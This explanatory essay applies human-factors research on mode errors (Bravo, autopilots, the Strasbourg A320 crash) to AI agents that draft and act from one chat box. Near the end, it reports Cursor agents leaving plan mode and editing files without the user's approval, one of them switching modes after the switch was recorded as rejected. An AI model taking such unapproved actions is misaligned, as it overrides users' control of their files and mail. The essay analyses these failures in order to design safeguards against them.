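# Mode errors in AI agents that both draft and execute from one chat interface

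## How one chat box came to both draft and act

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that writes replies and also takes actions, such as editing files or sending messages. A plain chatbot only writes replies. Many products now put both behind one chat box, so a request typed in ordinary language may produce text or change somebody's files or mailbox, depending on the product, its settings and how the model interprets the request.

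This convenience brings back mode errors. Human factors specialists, who study how people operate machines, have recorded these errors in text editors, airliner cockpits and other automation since the 1980s. A mode is a system state that determines what an input does. A mode error is an input that would be right in the mode the user believes is active but is wrong in the actual mode. In an agent product the input is a sentence, and a sentence meant for a draft can make the agent cancel an order or overwrite a file.

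### From replies to tool calls

A language model on its own produces text. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that the surrounding software carries out. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes this process in five steps. Suppose an office assistant has access to its user's email and files, and the user types "write to the suppliers and cancel Friday's delivery". The steps might then run as follows.

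1. The application sends the model the user's sentence, together with a list of tools the model could use: one that searches files, say, one that saves a draft and one that sends an email.
2. The model returns a tool call. It names the file-search tool and gives the search terms.
3. The application runs the code for that tool.
4. The application passes the result, here the names and addresses of two suppliers, back to the model.
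5. The model writes a reply to the user or returns a further tool call, and the loop goes round again. The next call could name the email tool, with an address and a message as its arguments.

To send an email, the model writes a request and ordinary code carries it out, so a developer can put a check in that code. Without one, a query and an action look much alike. In the sample code in OpenAI's guide, a weather query and an email are neighbouring branches of the same function, and the sample reply gives the temperature in two cities before adding "I've sent that email to Bob". By default, the model determines when to use tools and how many to use, but a developer can limit which tools are available for a given turn or switch them all off.

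Function calling is older than most of the products that now rely on it. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced it to developers with the example of a request to email a friend about coffee, which the model converts into a call to a function named "send_email". OpenAI recognized the risk from the start but left developers to address it. The same announcement advised them to add a confirmation step before actions with real-world impact, and its first example of such an action was sending an email.

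Some agents also work through screens. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) describes AI that scrolls through pages and taps buttons on a user's command, and notes that commercial versions already modify files and place online orders. Such an agent might cancel Friday's delivery on the supplier's website without drafting an email.

### The step that disappeared

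When a chatbot could only return text, it did not matter much what the user meant by the sentence about the suppliers. The chatbot wrote an email, and the user read it, copied it into a mail program, filled in the addresses and pressed Send. These steps were a chore, and nobody had designed them as a safeguard, but they worked as one because the email could not go out until a person sent it.

In June 2026 ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, gained the ability to send email from the chat window through a connected Gmail or Outlook account. Graham Barlow, an editor, tried it a day after release and described the experience in TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*. He asked for a message to his own work address and left the contents to ChatGPT. A dialog box described the action and offered two buttons, Allow and Deny. He clicked Details to read the exact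 email, then Allow, and it arrived seconds later. He liked being able to send an email without interrupting his flow, but that interruption used to separate drafting an email from sending it.

The dialog box Barlow saw is a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a particular action before the agent takes it. Other office assistants have these prompts too. Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across Microsoft's office programs, defines "action approval" as a pause before a sensitive action, such as sending an email, during which the user can approve or cancel it. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* applies the rule more broadly, to any action by its agent Work that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in an external system.

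A permission prompt restores a step between drafting and acting, but it differs from the step in a mail program. Barlow had to click once more to see the full text he was approving, whereas a mail program already shows it on the screen. Users can also change when ChatGPT asks for approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels, from "Always ask", under which ChatGPT requests approval even to read, to "Allow all actions", under which supported actions run without further prompts. The standard account-wide menu leaves out "Allow all actions", but it may be available for an individual app or account. OpenAI counts sending an email among the actions that can need additional review. Still, a user who chose a permissive level for a work mailbox weeks ago and has forgotten about it may have no Send step left before a message goes to the suppliers.

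### One sentence, two requests

"Write to the suppliers" has two natural readings. In everyday English, writing to someone means sending them something, but chatbots have usually responded to the same words by producing a text for the user to look over. The second half of the sentence, "cancel Friday's delivery", suggests action, but it could equally describe what the letter should say.

Sending emails when the user wanted drafts is usually a worse mistake than drafting emails the user wanted sent. Once the emails are sent, the suppliers may give Friday's slot to another customer, and a second email may not get it back. If the assistant only drafts them, the user can usually send them with a click. But a user who glances at a reply such as "I've written to both suppliers" may assume the emails were sent, close the window, and find a lorry at the gate on Friday. An assistant that always drafts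 is therefore safer, but its users can still be wrong about what it has done.

One response is to have a mode, rather than the wording of the request, determine whether the agent drafts or acts. In plan mode, an agent may read and propose but is not supposed to change anything. In act mode, which products also call agent, build or execution mode, it may carry out changes. If the office assistant is in plan mode, the request about the suppliers should produce a list of who is due to deliver on Friday and a proposed message to each. In act mode, the assistant could send the messages in response to the same request, typed into the same box.

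Plan modes first became common in coding tools. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta et al., 2026) lists Claude Code, VS Code, Cursor and Cline among the tools that adopted one, and describes the usual sequence: the agent asks clarifying questions, presents a plan, and starts work once the user agrees. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues built a plan mode for Microsoft Excel, which Microsoft has since released in Excel Copilot.

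The handoff is the step where the user approves a plan and the agent switches from plan mode to act mode. It generally takes one click. In the Excel prototype, the user clicks "Execute Plan" or a variant that runs the plan only up to a chosen step. According to Replit's *Plan vs. Build Mode*, the company's app-building agent offers "Build here" and "Build in background", and by default the background option holds its changes until the user has reviewed them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the click that approves the plan also sets how closely the user will supervise the work. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can approve the plan and let the agent work with few prompts, approve it and review each edit, or keep planning.

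A handoff therefore gives the agent more authority than a permission prompt does, because the user approves a plan before the agent has worked out all the actions in it. A user who clicks Allow on a single email knows, or can find out, exactly what will be sent and to whom.

### What products call their modes

Makers do not agree on what to call their modes or what the modes should separate. The table covers four coding tools and four assistants for office or browser work, as their makers described them between May and October 2026. Besides the pages already named, its sources are Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* for CoCo Desktop, a tool for code and databases; xAI's *Plan Mode* for its coding agent; OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*; and Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. Microsoft describes a new starting point for Copilot, called Home and still rolling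 out, that brings Chat and Cowork together.

| Product | Names of the modes | How the user switches | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Manual, Accept edits, Plan, Auto; also Don't ask and Bypass permissions for special set-ups | Shift+Tab in a terminal; a menu by the text box in other versions | Anthropic |
| Replit Agent | Build (the default), Plan | Plan toggle in the chat box; approving a plan starts the build | Replit |
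| CoCo Desktop | Agent (the default) with Plan inside it; Ask; Edit | Mode picker, Shift+Tab or the Build button; the agent can propose a switch | Snowflake |
| xAI's coding agent | Normal, Plan, Auto, Always-approve | Shift+Tab, or typing /plan; the agent can enter Plan on its own | xAI |
| Excel Copilot | Plan Mode, on or off | In the prototype, a button in the chat bar; "Execute Plan" starts the work | Kumar and colleagues |
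| ChatGPT | Chat, Work, Codex | Menu and toggle on desktop; dropdown for Chat and Work on mobile | OpenAI |
| Microsoft Copilot | Chat, Cowork | Both start from Home where it is available | Microsoft |
| Gemini | Agent, chosen as a tool | Tools, then Agent, in the text box | Google |

All four coding tools have a setting for planning before the agent edits anything, and three use the same keys to reach it. The office assistants' labels are less clear because they mostly sort requests by size. OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT Work* recommends Chat for questions, brainstorming and quick edits, and Work for tasks with several steps that should end in a finished result. It also notes that both can use plugins, which connect to outside services such as Gmail, so Chat is not a draft-only mode despite its name. A user who words the cancellation in Chat because it seems meant for talking is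 relying on the permission settings and the model's reading of the sentence to keep it a draft.

The names have also changed. OpenAI once ran a web agent called Operator on its own site, then folded it into an "agent mode" inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now states that agent mode is no longer available and directs users to Work, which launched in July 2026 (OpenAI, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). "Agent" is still the name of the default mode in CoCo Desktop and of a tool in Gemini. Seven weeks after the launch, the developer Simon Willison, who follows these products closely, called ChatGPT Work "extraordinarily confusing" as well as very powerful in a blog post introducing his own guide to it (Willison, 2026). This is one expert's impression, not a measure of how often people make mistakes, but few users will study the product as closely as he did.

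Act mode also covers a wide range of behaviour. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most edits and commands. In Auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and under Bypass permissions nearly everything runs unchecked. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, sessions now normally start in Auto instead of Manual, so habits formed under the old default can mislead users. Asking for a different mode in ordinary language does not change the mode. The model may follow the instruction "Only plan this for now", but the session switches to plan mode if the user puts "/plan" in front of the same request.

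To guard against sending the supplier emails by accident, a designer can let the user decide at different points whether to send them. With a mode, the user decides before typing, and with a permission prompt, just before the email is sent. With an undo function, the user decides afterwards, if the action can be undone at all. The designer can also rely on the model to interpret the request correctly, or to ask when it is unclear. A particular drawback of modes is that they only help users who know which one they are in. Should agent products separate planning from acting, and if so, how?

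## What a mode error is and what it is not

The psychologist Donald Norman defined the mode error in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), a study of roughly 1,000 incidents in which people did something they had not intended. About 200 came from his own collection, and the rest from other researchers and accident reports. Norman calls these actions slips and sorts them by source. Some begin when a person forms an intention, some when the wrong habit becomes active, and some when an action starts at the wrong moment.

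Norman puts mode errors in the first group. The person misjudges the situation and does what would have been right in the situation they had in mind. One man in the paper picked up his ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in." He knew how to answer both a phone and a knock, but mistook the ring for a knock. Norman warns that most slips have several causes, and that strong habit could also explain this one.

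The name comes from text editors with one mode for entering text and another for giving commands, and most of Norman's examples involve computers. But his category also includes the mistake of a man who reaches up to take off glasses he isn't wearing. For agents, the category works better when limited to mistakes about the state of a system.

Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, based his definition on the interface instead of the person. *Meanings, Modes, Monotony, and Myths*, a chapter of his book *The Humane Interface* (2000), builds on the locus of attention, the one thing a person is attending to at a given moment. Raskin calls an interface modal for a gesture if its response to that gesture can vary with its current state and that state is not the user's locus of attention. A gesture is a series of actions that a person completes automatically once they start, such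 as typing a familiar word.

The same product can therefore be modal for one request and not for another. In the office assistant, "Which suppliers are due on Friday?" should get the same answer in plan mode and in act mode, but "Cancel Friday's delivery" should not. Displaying the mode is also not enough. A user who has just clicked a Plan button is thinking about the mode, but ten minutes later is probably thinking about suppliers, and the interface has become modal again with no change to the screen. A designer therefore can't tell from the layout alone whether a product passes the test.

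### Typing "edit" in Bravo

Norman's worst example is an experimental text editor in which typing the word "edit" in the wrong mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then made the damage impossible to undo. He does not name the editor, but the behaviour matches Bravo, which Xerox developed for its Alto computer. Xerox's *Bravo Manual* (1979) explains that users give a command by typing its first letter, in upper or lower case, and three of the four letters in "edit" are commands.

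| Key | What the typist expects | What Bravo does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e | Adds an "e" | Everything: selects the entire document |
| d | Adds a "d" | Delete: removes the selection |
| i | Adds an "i" | Insert: treats whatever comes next as text |
| t | Adds a "t" | Adds a "t" |

The document now contains only the letter t. Bravo is now in the mode the typist had assumed it was in, so it will insert the next word as text.

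The manual also explains why Undo doesn't help. Undo reverses only the latest command, which is now the insertion, and a second Undo brings the insertion back, so the typist can't undo the deletion. If the typist had stopped after "edi" and pressed Escape, the document should have returned, because an insertion with nothing typed repeats the last text inserted or deleted. A saved copy would still survive on disk, and the manual refers users who lose unsaved changes to a replay procedure that might recover them.

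Bravo did give its users some warning. Two lines at the top of the screen described what they could do next and what they had just done, and a blinking caret appeared when Bravo was ready for text. The manual advises learners to make a habit of looking at those lines. A typist looking at the manuscript would miss them, so Bravo was still modal by Raskin's test. In *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste* (2012), Larry Tesler, who later helped rebuild Bravo with a largely modeless interface, gives the same kind of accident as a reason to avoid modes.

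### Believed mode and actual mode

Two state diagrams make the definition exact, one for the system and one for what the user believes about it. Each has a circle for every mode and an arrow for every input that changes the mode. Both diagrams receive the same inputs, and at any moment their current modes form a pair, written here as (believed, actual). The typist in Bravo starts in (text, command), and the letter i changes the pair to (text, text).

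Mode confusion is possible if any sequence of inputs can make the mode the user believes the system is in, *b*, differ from its actual mode, *a*. A mode error is an input that goes wrong because of this mismatch. If *r(x, mode)* is the system's response to an input *x* in a given mode, then *x* is a mode error when *b* and *a* differ, and the user wanted *r(x, b)* but got an unwanted *r(x, a)*. A user can therefore be confused for an hour without making a mode error. For example, if the office assistant is in act mode and the user believes it is in plan mode, nothing goes wrong as long as the user only asks questions.

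A pair can become mismatched because the user misunderstands how the system works, or because the user understands it perfectly but has lost track of its state. In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) describe how Degani set his cruise control at 40 miles per hour while driving on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control, so he took his foot off the pedal and expected to coast up to the intersection. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, which was luckily empty.

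Andre and Degani's diagram of the car has five levels of control, from fully manual to fully automatic. The switches look identical in two of them, one where the cruise control is on but has no set speed to return to, and one where the driver is overriding a set speed with the pedal. A driver who lifts a foot can't tell from the switches whether the car will keep slowing down or hold 40 mph. Andre and Degani point out that even a complete and accurate understanding of the system would not help. They assume that drivers should not have to rely on memory, which is demanding but reasonable when a state can last ten miles.

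### Searching flight software for mismatches

A person can trace the pairs for a text editor by hand, but an autopilot has too many combinations. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, uses a computer to trace them. He describes the automation and a plausible mental model of it as two state machines, runs them together through every possible sequence of inputs, and looks for a point where they no longer match. This exhaustive search is called model checking.

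His example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude, which armed "capture", the function that makes the aircraft level off at the chosen height. As the aircraft came close, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode, and because capture was disarmed, nothing stopped the climb at 5,000 feet. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500. The only sign that capture was no longer armed was a small display window that had gone blank.

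Rushby's model of the autopilot needs only two variables, the current climb mode and whether capture is armed. His model of the pilot needs one, because this pilot believes that capture stays on until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot turns it off. The two models match if the pilot believes capture is on exactly when the autopilot has it armed or is already levelling off. In 0.24 seconds the search found a sequence that broke this rule, and it was the same sequence the captain had followed. The pilot arms capture, the aircraft approaches the altitude, and the pilot then changes the rate of climb.

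Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already analysed the incident by hand and suggested two changes to the design, warning that these might disturb other behaviour. Rushby added the changes to his model and found a new mismatch, in which a pilot who pressed the altitude-hold button would disarm capture without expecting to. He corrected this and found another. A pilot who pressed the capture button a second time while the aircraft was levelling off would believe that capture was off, but the aircraft would continue to level off. After one more change, the search covered every reachable state and found no mismatch.

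Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could flip the pilot's belief at any time, and mismatches appeared in many places. When he added a light that showed whether capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action, none of the pilot's actions led to a surprise. However, the modeled pilot never forgets to check the light, and Raskin objects that real people do.

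Rushby says he doesn't know whether his model matches the real autopilot, because he built it to explain the method. No one can read a pilot's mental model directly, so he chose one that seemed plausible. His search shows where a design could mislead a pilot with that mental model, but not how many pilots have it.

Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, applied similar tools to a fuller specification. A flight guidance system compares the aircraft's state with the desired one and works out how to correct the difference. One of its modes, ROLL, is a default that takes over when another mode ends, and pilots in this design never select it directly. The researchers began with 19 known ways of entering ROLL and tried to prove that there were no others. The proof failed and exposed two more. None of the 21 was surprising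 in retrospect, but people who knew the specification had not listed them all.

Joshi and colleagues also examined the switch for the pilot's flight director, which displays guidance on the pilot's screen. Pressing the switch can turn off the labels that show the active modes, depending partly on whether the copilot's flight director is on. The pilot can only find that out by looking at the copilot's display. Joshi and colleagues call this a hidden mode, meaning a state that changes how the system responds but that the system does not announce to the operator. They doubt that this one would cause much confusion in practice. Their specification was a representative example rather than a product in service, and they analysed only part of it.

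Agent products can have hidden modes too, such as a permission level that the chat box doesn't show.

### "Let's use it"

A user's report about Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows how a mismatch can arise. In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*, a post on Cursor's forum about a version from March 2026, Paul Baumgarten describes working on a plan in plan mode. He and the agent were discussing a heading, and he replied "let's use it", meaning that the heading should go into the plan. The agent instead carried out the entire plan and changed his files. He was surprised that it could edit anything in plan mode.

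This is a single user's report, and the cause of the problem is unclear. Cursor's staff directed Baumgarten to a setting that lists the mode changes the agent may make without asking. They said Cursor shouldn't have switched him automatically unless the list included the change from plan to agent mode. He posted his settings, and later reported that it had happened again and that the switch was automatic. Staff could not reproduce the problem, but they later announced that an update had fixed it.

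The table follows his account through the diagram, using "act" for what Cursor calls agent mode. The last row is hypothetical. The final column shows what the actual mode would be if only a button could start the work.

| Input | Believed mode afterwards | Actual mode afterwards | Actual mode with a button only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A request for a plan | Plan | Plan | Plan |
| "Let's use it", about a heading | Plan | Act | Plan |
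| "Drop the section on old tests" | Plan | Act | Plan |

Baumgarten correctly believed he was in plan mode when he typed "let's use it", so by the strict definition his message was not a mode error. The agent misread his request, which led to a mode change he had not commanded. The pair became (plan, act), and any mode error would come with his next message. If he had not noticed the switch and had typed "drop the section on old tests", the agent might have deleted the tests themselves, whereas in plan mode it would have removed only a few lines from a document. He noticed the switch because files had changed. If the agent had been sending emails, he would have noticed only after they had gone out.

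Before the switch, though, Baumgarten knew which mode he was in but mistakenly thought that plan mode would block edits until he gave an explicit command. Joshi and colleagues also count this as mode confusion, because an operator can know the active mode and still misunderstand how the automation behaves in it.

He suggests three fixes. Cursor could require clear phrases such as "execute the plan" or "go ahead", the agent could ask what he meant when a phrase was ambiguous, or the software could restrict the agent to read-only tools until he pressed the Build button. The first leaves much of the problem unsolved, because "go ahead" is just as natural a reply to a suggested heading. The second depends on the model detecting the ambiguity, which it apparently didn't do in this case.

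When only the button counts as approval, a single click is the only way to move the agent from plan to act. If typed approval also counts, any sentence the model might interpret as a yes can move it, and nobody can list those sentences in advance.

Rushby's method can check this without predicting how the language model will interpret anything. He lets his models do more than the real system could, including things that are physically impossible. If even the looser version never reaches a bad state, the real system won't either. The equivalent for an agent is to assume that it may misread any message as approval. With typed approval, one message is then enough to get from (plan, plan) to (plan, act). With the button, no number of messages is enough, provided that ordinary code keeps the editing tools from the model until the click. If the button only tells the model that it may begin, a misreading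 could still set off edits.

The button does not prevent every mismatch. After the agent finishes its work, a user may start discussing the next change, believing the product has gone back to plan mode. If it is still in act mode, the pair is (plan, act) again. The button also makes the opposite mismatch more likely, because a user may type "go ahead", assume the work has started and come back an hour later to find nothing done.

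### Other failures that look like mode errors

To tell whether an agent's unwanted action resulted from a mode error, it is usually enough to ask whether the user would have given the same input if they had known which mode was active and what the agent could do in it. If they would not have, it was a mode error; otherwise, the problem has another cause, and better mode labels won't fix it. The examples below are invented.

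| Failure | Example with the office assistant | Remedy that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mode error | The user believes plan mode is on and asks for a cancellation in order to check the wording. The agent sends it. | Make the mode harder to lose track of, or make the result depend less on it |
| Misread request in the right mode | The user knows the agent will act, and asks it to cancel "next Friday". It cancels this Friday. | A clarifying question, or a preview of the exact action |
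| Agent that breaks its mode's rules | The product is in plan mode, as the user believes, and the agent sends the email anyway. | Software that withholds the sending tool in plan mode |
| Bad plan, knowingly approved | The user reads a plan to cancel both suppliers, approves it, and later realises that the office needed one of the deliveries. | Clearer plans, more time to check them, and a way to reverse the result |
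| Excessive permissions | The task involves two suppliers, but the agent can write to every contact. A mistake reaches all of them. | Access to only what the task requires |

A remedy for one failure may not help with another, or may make it worse. A bright "Plan" badge helps a user who has lost track of the mode, but if the agent can send email in plan mode, the badge gives the user false confidence. Withholding the sending tool in plan mode solves that problem, but it doesn't help a user who reads a bad plan and approves it. Norman excludes that last kind of mistake from his study. He doesn't count errors in choosing goals and making decisions as slips, because the person did what they intended to do.

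Excessive permissions differ from the other rows because they can exist for months without causing trouble, but they increase the damage when something else goes wrong. They can also overlap with mode errors. A user who knowingly lets ChatGPT act in a work mailbox without asking for approval may be taking too large a risk. If the user later forgets the setting and types a request expecting an approval dialog, they also make a mode error.

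Real incidents can involve several failures at once. Baumgarten's began with a misread request. If his settings did not allow the switch, Cursor also broke the rules of its own plan mode. After the switch, his belief about the mode was out of date. The fix will depend on which of these a developer treats as the problem. Cursor's staff suggested adding a "User-level Rule", a standing instruction to the agent, if the problem kept recurring. That might make a misreading less likely, but the model would still have to interpret the instruction. Baumgarten proposed read-only tools, which would block the edits even if the model misread him.

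### Why sentences are harder to classify than keystrokes

Researchers could count mode errors in text editors from the keystrokes. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) had 24 people insert the string "errorerror" after every capitalised word in a document. The editor was a simplified version of vi, in which letters move the cursor in one mode and enter text in the other. A j or a k in the text meant the person had tried to move the cursor in text mode, and part of "errorerror" among the cursor commands meant the person had tried to type in command mode. The experimenters knew what each person was trying to do because they had set the task.

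Some keystrokes were hard to classify. Pressing Escape in command mode only sounds a beep. Some people may have pressed it because they were mistaken about the mode, but experienced vi users often press it as a precaution. Sellen and colleagues therefore analyzed both a "liberal" count that included these presses and a "conservative" count that left them out. In half of the conditions, participants switched modes with a foot pedal instead of the keyboard, so the researchers also had to separate mode errors from bad timing. If a wrong key came within 200 milliseconds of the pedal's response, they attributed it to poor coordination between hand and foot.

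An agent's log gives much less evidence of a mode error. A stray j in a document looks wrong, but "cancel Friday's delivery" is a reasonable thing to type in either mode, so the words don't reveal which mode the user had in mind. Unlike a key in vi, the same sentence can also produce different results in the same mode, because the model has to interpret it and may not do so the same way each time. If the agent sends an email that the user only wanted to see, the log will show the sentence, the mode and the tool call. It won't show whether the user was wrong about the mode, or knew it and expected the agent to take "write to the suppliers" as a request for a draft.

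Telling these users apart requires knowing what they believed when they typed the request, and their memory of that is unreliable once they have seen the result. For his collection, Norman used only slips that the person or an observer had written down immediately afterwards, and he tried to include what the person had been thinking. A study of agent users would need a similar method, such as asking about the mode right after an unwanted action, and probably both a liberal and a conservative count. Baumgarten's post is useful because he explained what he had meant by "it". Without that explanation, the record would look much like that of a user who approved a plan and then regretted it.

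## When the system changes mode by itself

In a text editor like Bravo, the mode changes only when the user presses a key, so a user who leaves and comes back will find the editor in the same mode. Most of the early research on mode errors concerned machines like this.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that airliner cockpits needed a broader concept of mode error. They studied how pilots work with the flight management system, which can fly an aircraft along a programmed route from take-off to landing. The system changes mode repeatedly on the way, and the crew may have set up a change long before it happens or done nothing to cause it. Mode errors in a text editor are errors of commission, in which the user does the wrong thing. A pilot can also make an error of omission by failing to step in when the automation has started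 doing something unwanted.

Pilots thus have to track the automation as well as the aircraft. Mode awareness, as Sarter and Woods use the term, includes anticipating what the automation will do next. Pilots check the mode display when they expect a change rather than watching it for the whole flight, so they can easily miss a change they didn't expect. Sarter and Woods trace lapses in mode awareness to pilots' mistaken ideas of how the modes work and to displays that take too much effort to interpret.

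### Where the changes come from

In early automation, only the operator's input changed the mode. Sarter and Woods identify two other sources of mode changes. The environment can trigger a change, as when an aircraft reaches a preset altitude and the autopilot starts to level off. The system's own logic can also trigger one, as when the automation changes mode to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration.

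The effect of operator input also became harder to predict, because the same action could select different modes at different moments. Sarter and Woods give the example of an airliner that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. The airliner had a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle, the aircraft maintains its speed by pitching down, and the automation ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route. A pilot could select this mode by pulling a knob, but entering a lower target altitude also selected it if the aircraft was already within 200 feet of its current target. Sarter and Woods conclude that the pilot entered a lower altitude without realising how close he was to the earlier target. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

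This was an indirect mode change, because the pilot used the controls to set an altitude, not to choose a mode. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, treat such changes as one cause of automation surprise, which occurs when the automation does something the crew didn't expect or fails to do something they did. The misunderstanding usually begins well before the surprise. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover it from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the displays, such as when the aircraft flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they may have little time to recover. They say surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user has gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing.

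Automation can also surprise people by doing nothing. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study of 20 airline pilots, several entered a new target for the flight path but didn't activate a mode that would act on it, and were surprised when the aircraft carried on as before. Sarter and Woods contrast this with talking to a human colleague, who would understand that the pilot wants to reach the new target. A user who types "go ahead" in plan mode and expects the work to start makes much the same assumption.

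### Seventy degrees off course

*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reproduces a report that the captain of a Boeing 737-700 filed in December 2007 with NASA's confidential safety reporting system. The captain was flying with the autopilot in heading select, which turns the aircraft to a selected compass heading and holds it there. Air traffic control had assigned a heading of 325 degrees. As the aircraft passed a heading of about 300 degrees in the turn, it hit wake turbulence from an aircraft ahead, and the roll mode changed to control wheel steering, which follows the pilots' movements of the control wheel instead of a selected heading.

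Neither pilot noticed. The aircraft turned past 325 degrees and kept going until a controller gave the pilots a corrective heading and, because of other traffic, told them not to delay their climb. The captain put the total deviation at about 70 degrees.

In the notation of the last section, the pair of modes went from (heading select, heading select) to (heading select, control wheel steering) without any command from the crew. The crew's error after that was letting the turn continue, not giving a wrong input. Someone watching a radar screen on the ground caught it.

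In another report in the same article, a trivial input changed the mode. The first officer of a DC-9 was cleaning the cockpit with a wet wipe and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb. Light turbulence hid the slow climb from the crew until an altitude alert went off, and the aircraft rose about 300 feet too high.

### The descent near Strasbourg

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) found that the autopilot's mode almost certainly did not change during the descent, although the crew may well have believed that it had.

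Pilots could set a descent on the A320's autopilot as a slope in degrees (flight path angle mode) or as a rate in feet per minute (vertical speed mode). Both modes used the same knob and display window.

| | Flight path angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits in the window | 3.3 | 33 |
| What the autopilot does | Descends on a slope of 3.3 degrees | Descends at 3,300 feet per minute |
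| Approximate rate on this approach | 800 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
| One click of the knob | 0.1 degrees | 100 feet per minute |

The window left off the last two zeros of the vertical speed. Small letters beside the number showed the mode, but the digits were three times as large. The pilot changed mode by pressing a button in the middle of the panel, some distance from the knob. An identical button right next to the knob switched the altitude display to metres.

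The captain had planned to approach the runway from the opposite end, using the procedure he knew best on the A320. When the controller told him that departing aircraft would delay this, he agreed to a different approach. The controller began giving him headings to shorten the route. On the way, the captain briefed the new approach and correctly converted the chart's 5.5 percent slope to an angle of 3.3 degrees. Air Inter's procedures called for flight path angle mode before the turn towards the runway, but on the A320 selecting that mode also changed the steering mode. The Commission thinks the captain may have put off the change because the existing mode made it easier to follow the controller's headings.

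He turned too tightly and ended up to one side of the approach path. Both pilots were busy correcting this and lowering the flaps and landing gear when the descent began at 18:19:39 Universal Time. The aircraft was at the correct distance from the airport, but it was soon descending at about four times the normal rate. The vertical speed display turned amber after roughly 20 seconds and stayed amber.

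At 18:20:09 the captain noticed that the airspeed was rising and extended the airbrakes without asking why. Twelve seconds later he said they would have to watch that the aircraft didn't descend, but the co-pilot was announcing that they had reached the approach path, and the crew turned their attention back to steering. At 18:20:36 an automatic voice called out a height of 200 feet. The aircraft hit the mountain a second later with the autopilot still on.

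### How sure the investigators were

The Commission listed every cause it could think of for the steep descent, arranged them in a tree, and removed the branches that the evidence ruled out. This left three explanations.

The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), a chapter of the report, rates two explanations "quite probable". The first is that the crew mistakenly believed they were in flight path angle mode, because the captain had forgotten to press the mode button or had pressed the identical one beside the knob. The second is that the captain knew he was in vertical speed mode but mechanically dialled in the number from his briefing. The chapter calls a fault in the panel "very improbable", although one later appeared in another A320 and corrupted the pilot's chosen value before it reached the autopilot. A hasty spin of the knob could also have produced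 a steep descent, but it would have had to stop by chance on the same two digits as the briefed angle.

In the chapter on causes, the Commission says it could not explain the descent "with any degree of certainty". But in another chapter, *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), it says that confusion between the two modes "appeared probable". Some later accounts sound more confident. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, says in *Airbus A320-111* that the investigators considered this confusion "highly probable".

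If the captain knew the mode and dialled the wrong number from habit, a clearer mode label might not have prevented the slip. Airbus's change to the display should help whichever of the two leading explanations is right. According to the FAA, the window now shows a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300", which is hard to mistake for an angle of 3.3 degrees.

The Commission also declined to blame the panel alone, and could not show that its layout directly caused the accident. The pilots barely spoke to each other and skipped altitude checks that would have exposed the error. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which France didn't then require. Both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it. But crews in training often made the same kind of error. Incident reports suggested that in normal service, such an error went unnoticed for some time about once every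 100,000 flying hours. The Commission warned that figures from such reports tend to be too low.

### Coding agents that left plan mode

The crew near Strasbourg probably thought the mode had changed when it hadn't. Users of coding agents describe the opposite problem, where the product left plan mode while they thought it was still in it. Baumgarten's "let's use it" was one case, and Cursor's forum has others that are harder to explain by an ambiguous phrase.

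*I can't believe this bug is back again*, a post about a version of Cursor from April 2026, describes an agent that had written a plan and asked the user a question about its scope. After the user answered, the agent replied that the plan already covered this and called a tool named SwitchMode, giving the reason that the plan was confirmed. The tool returned a message that the user had rejected the switch, but the next system message told the model that it was now in agent mode. The user stepped in before any files changed.

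The model treated an answer about the plan as approval of the plan, a misreading of the kind Baumgarten reported. The software then switched modes even though it had just recorded the switch as rejected. The user also quotes two conflicting instructions to the model, one forbidding any edits until the user explicitly asks for them and another telling it to "be proactive about switching to the optimal mode". That conflict may have contributed, but nobody from Cursor confirmed it.

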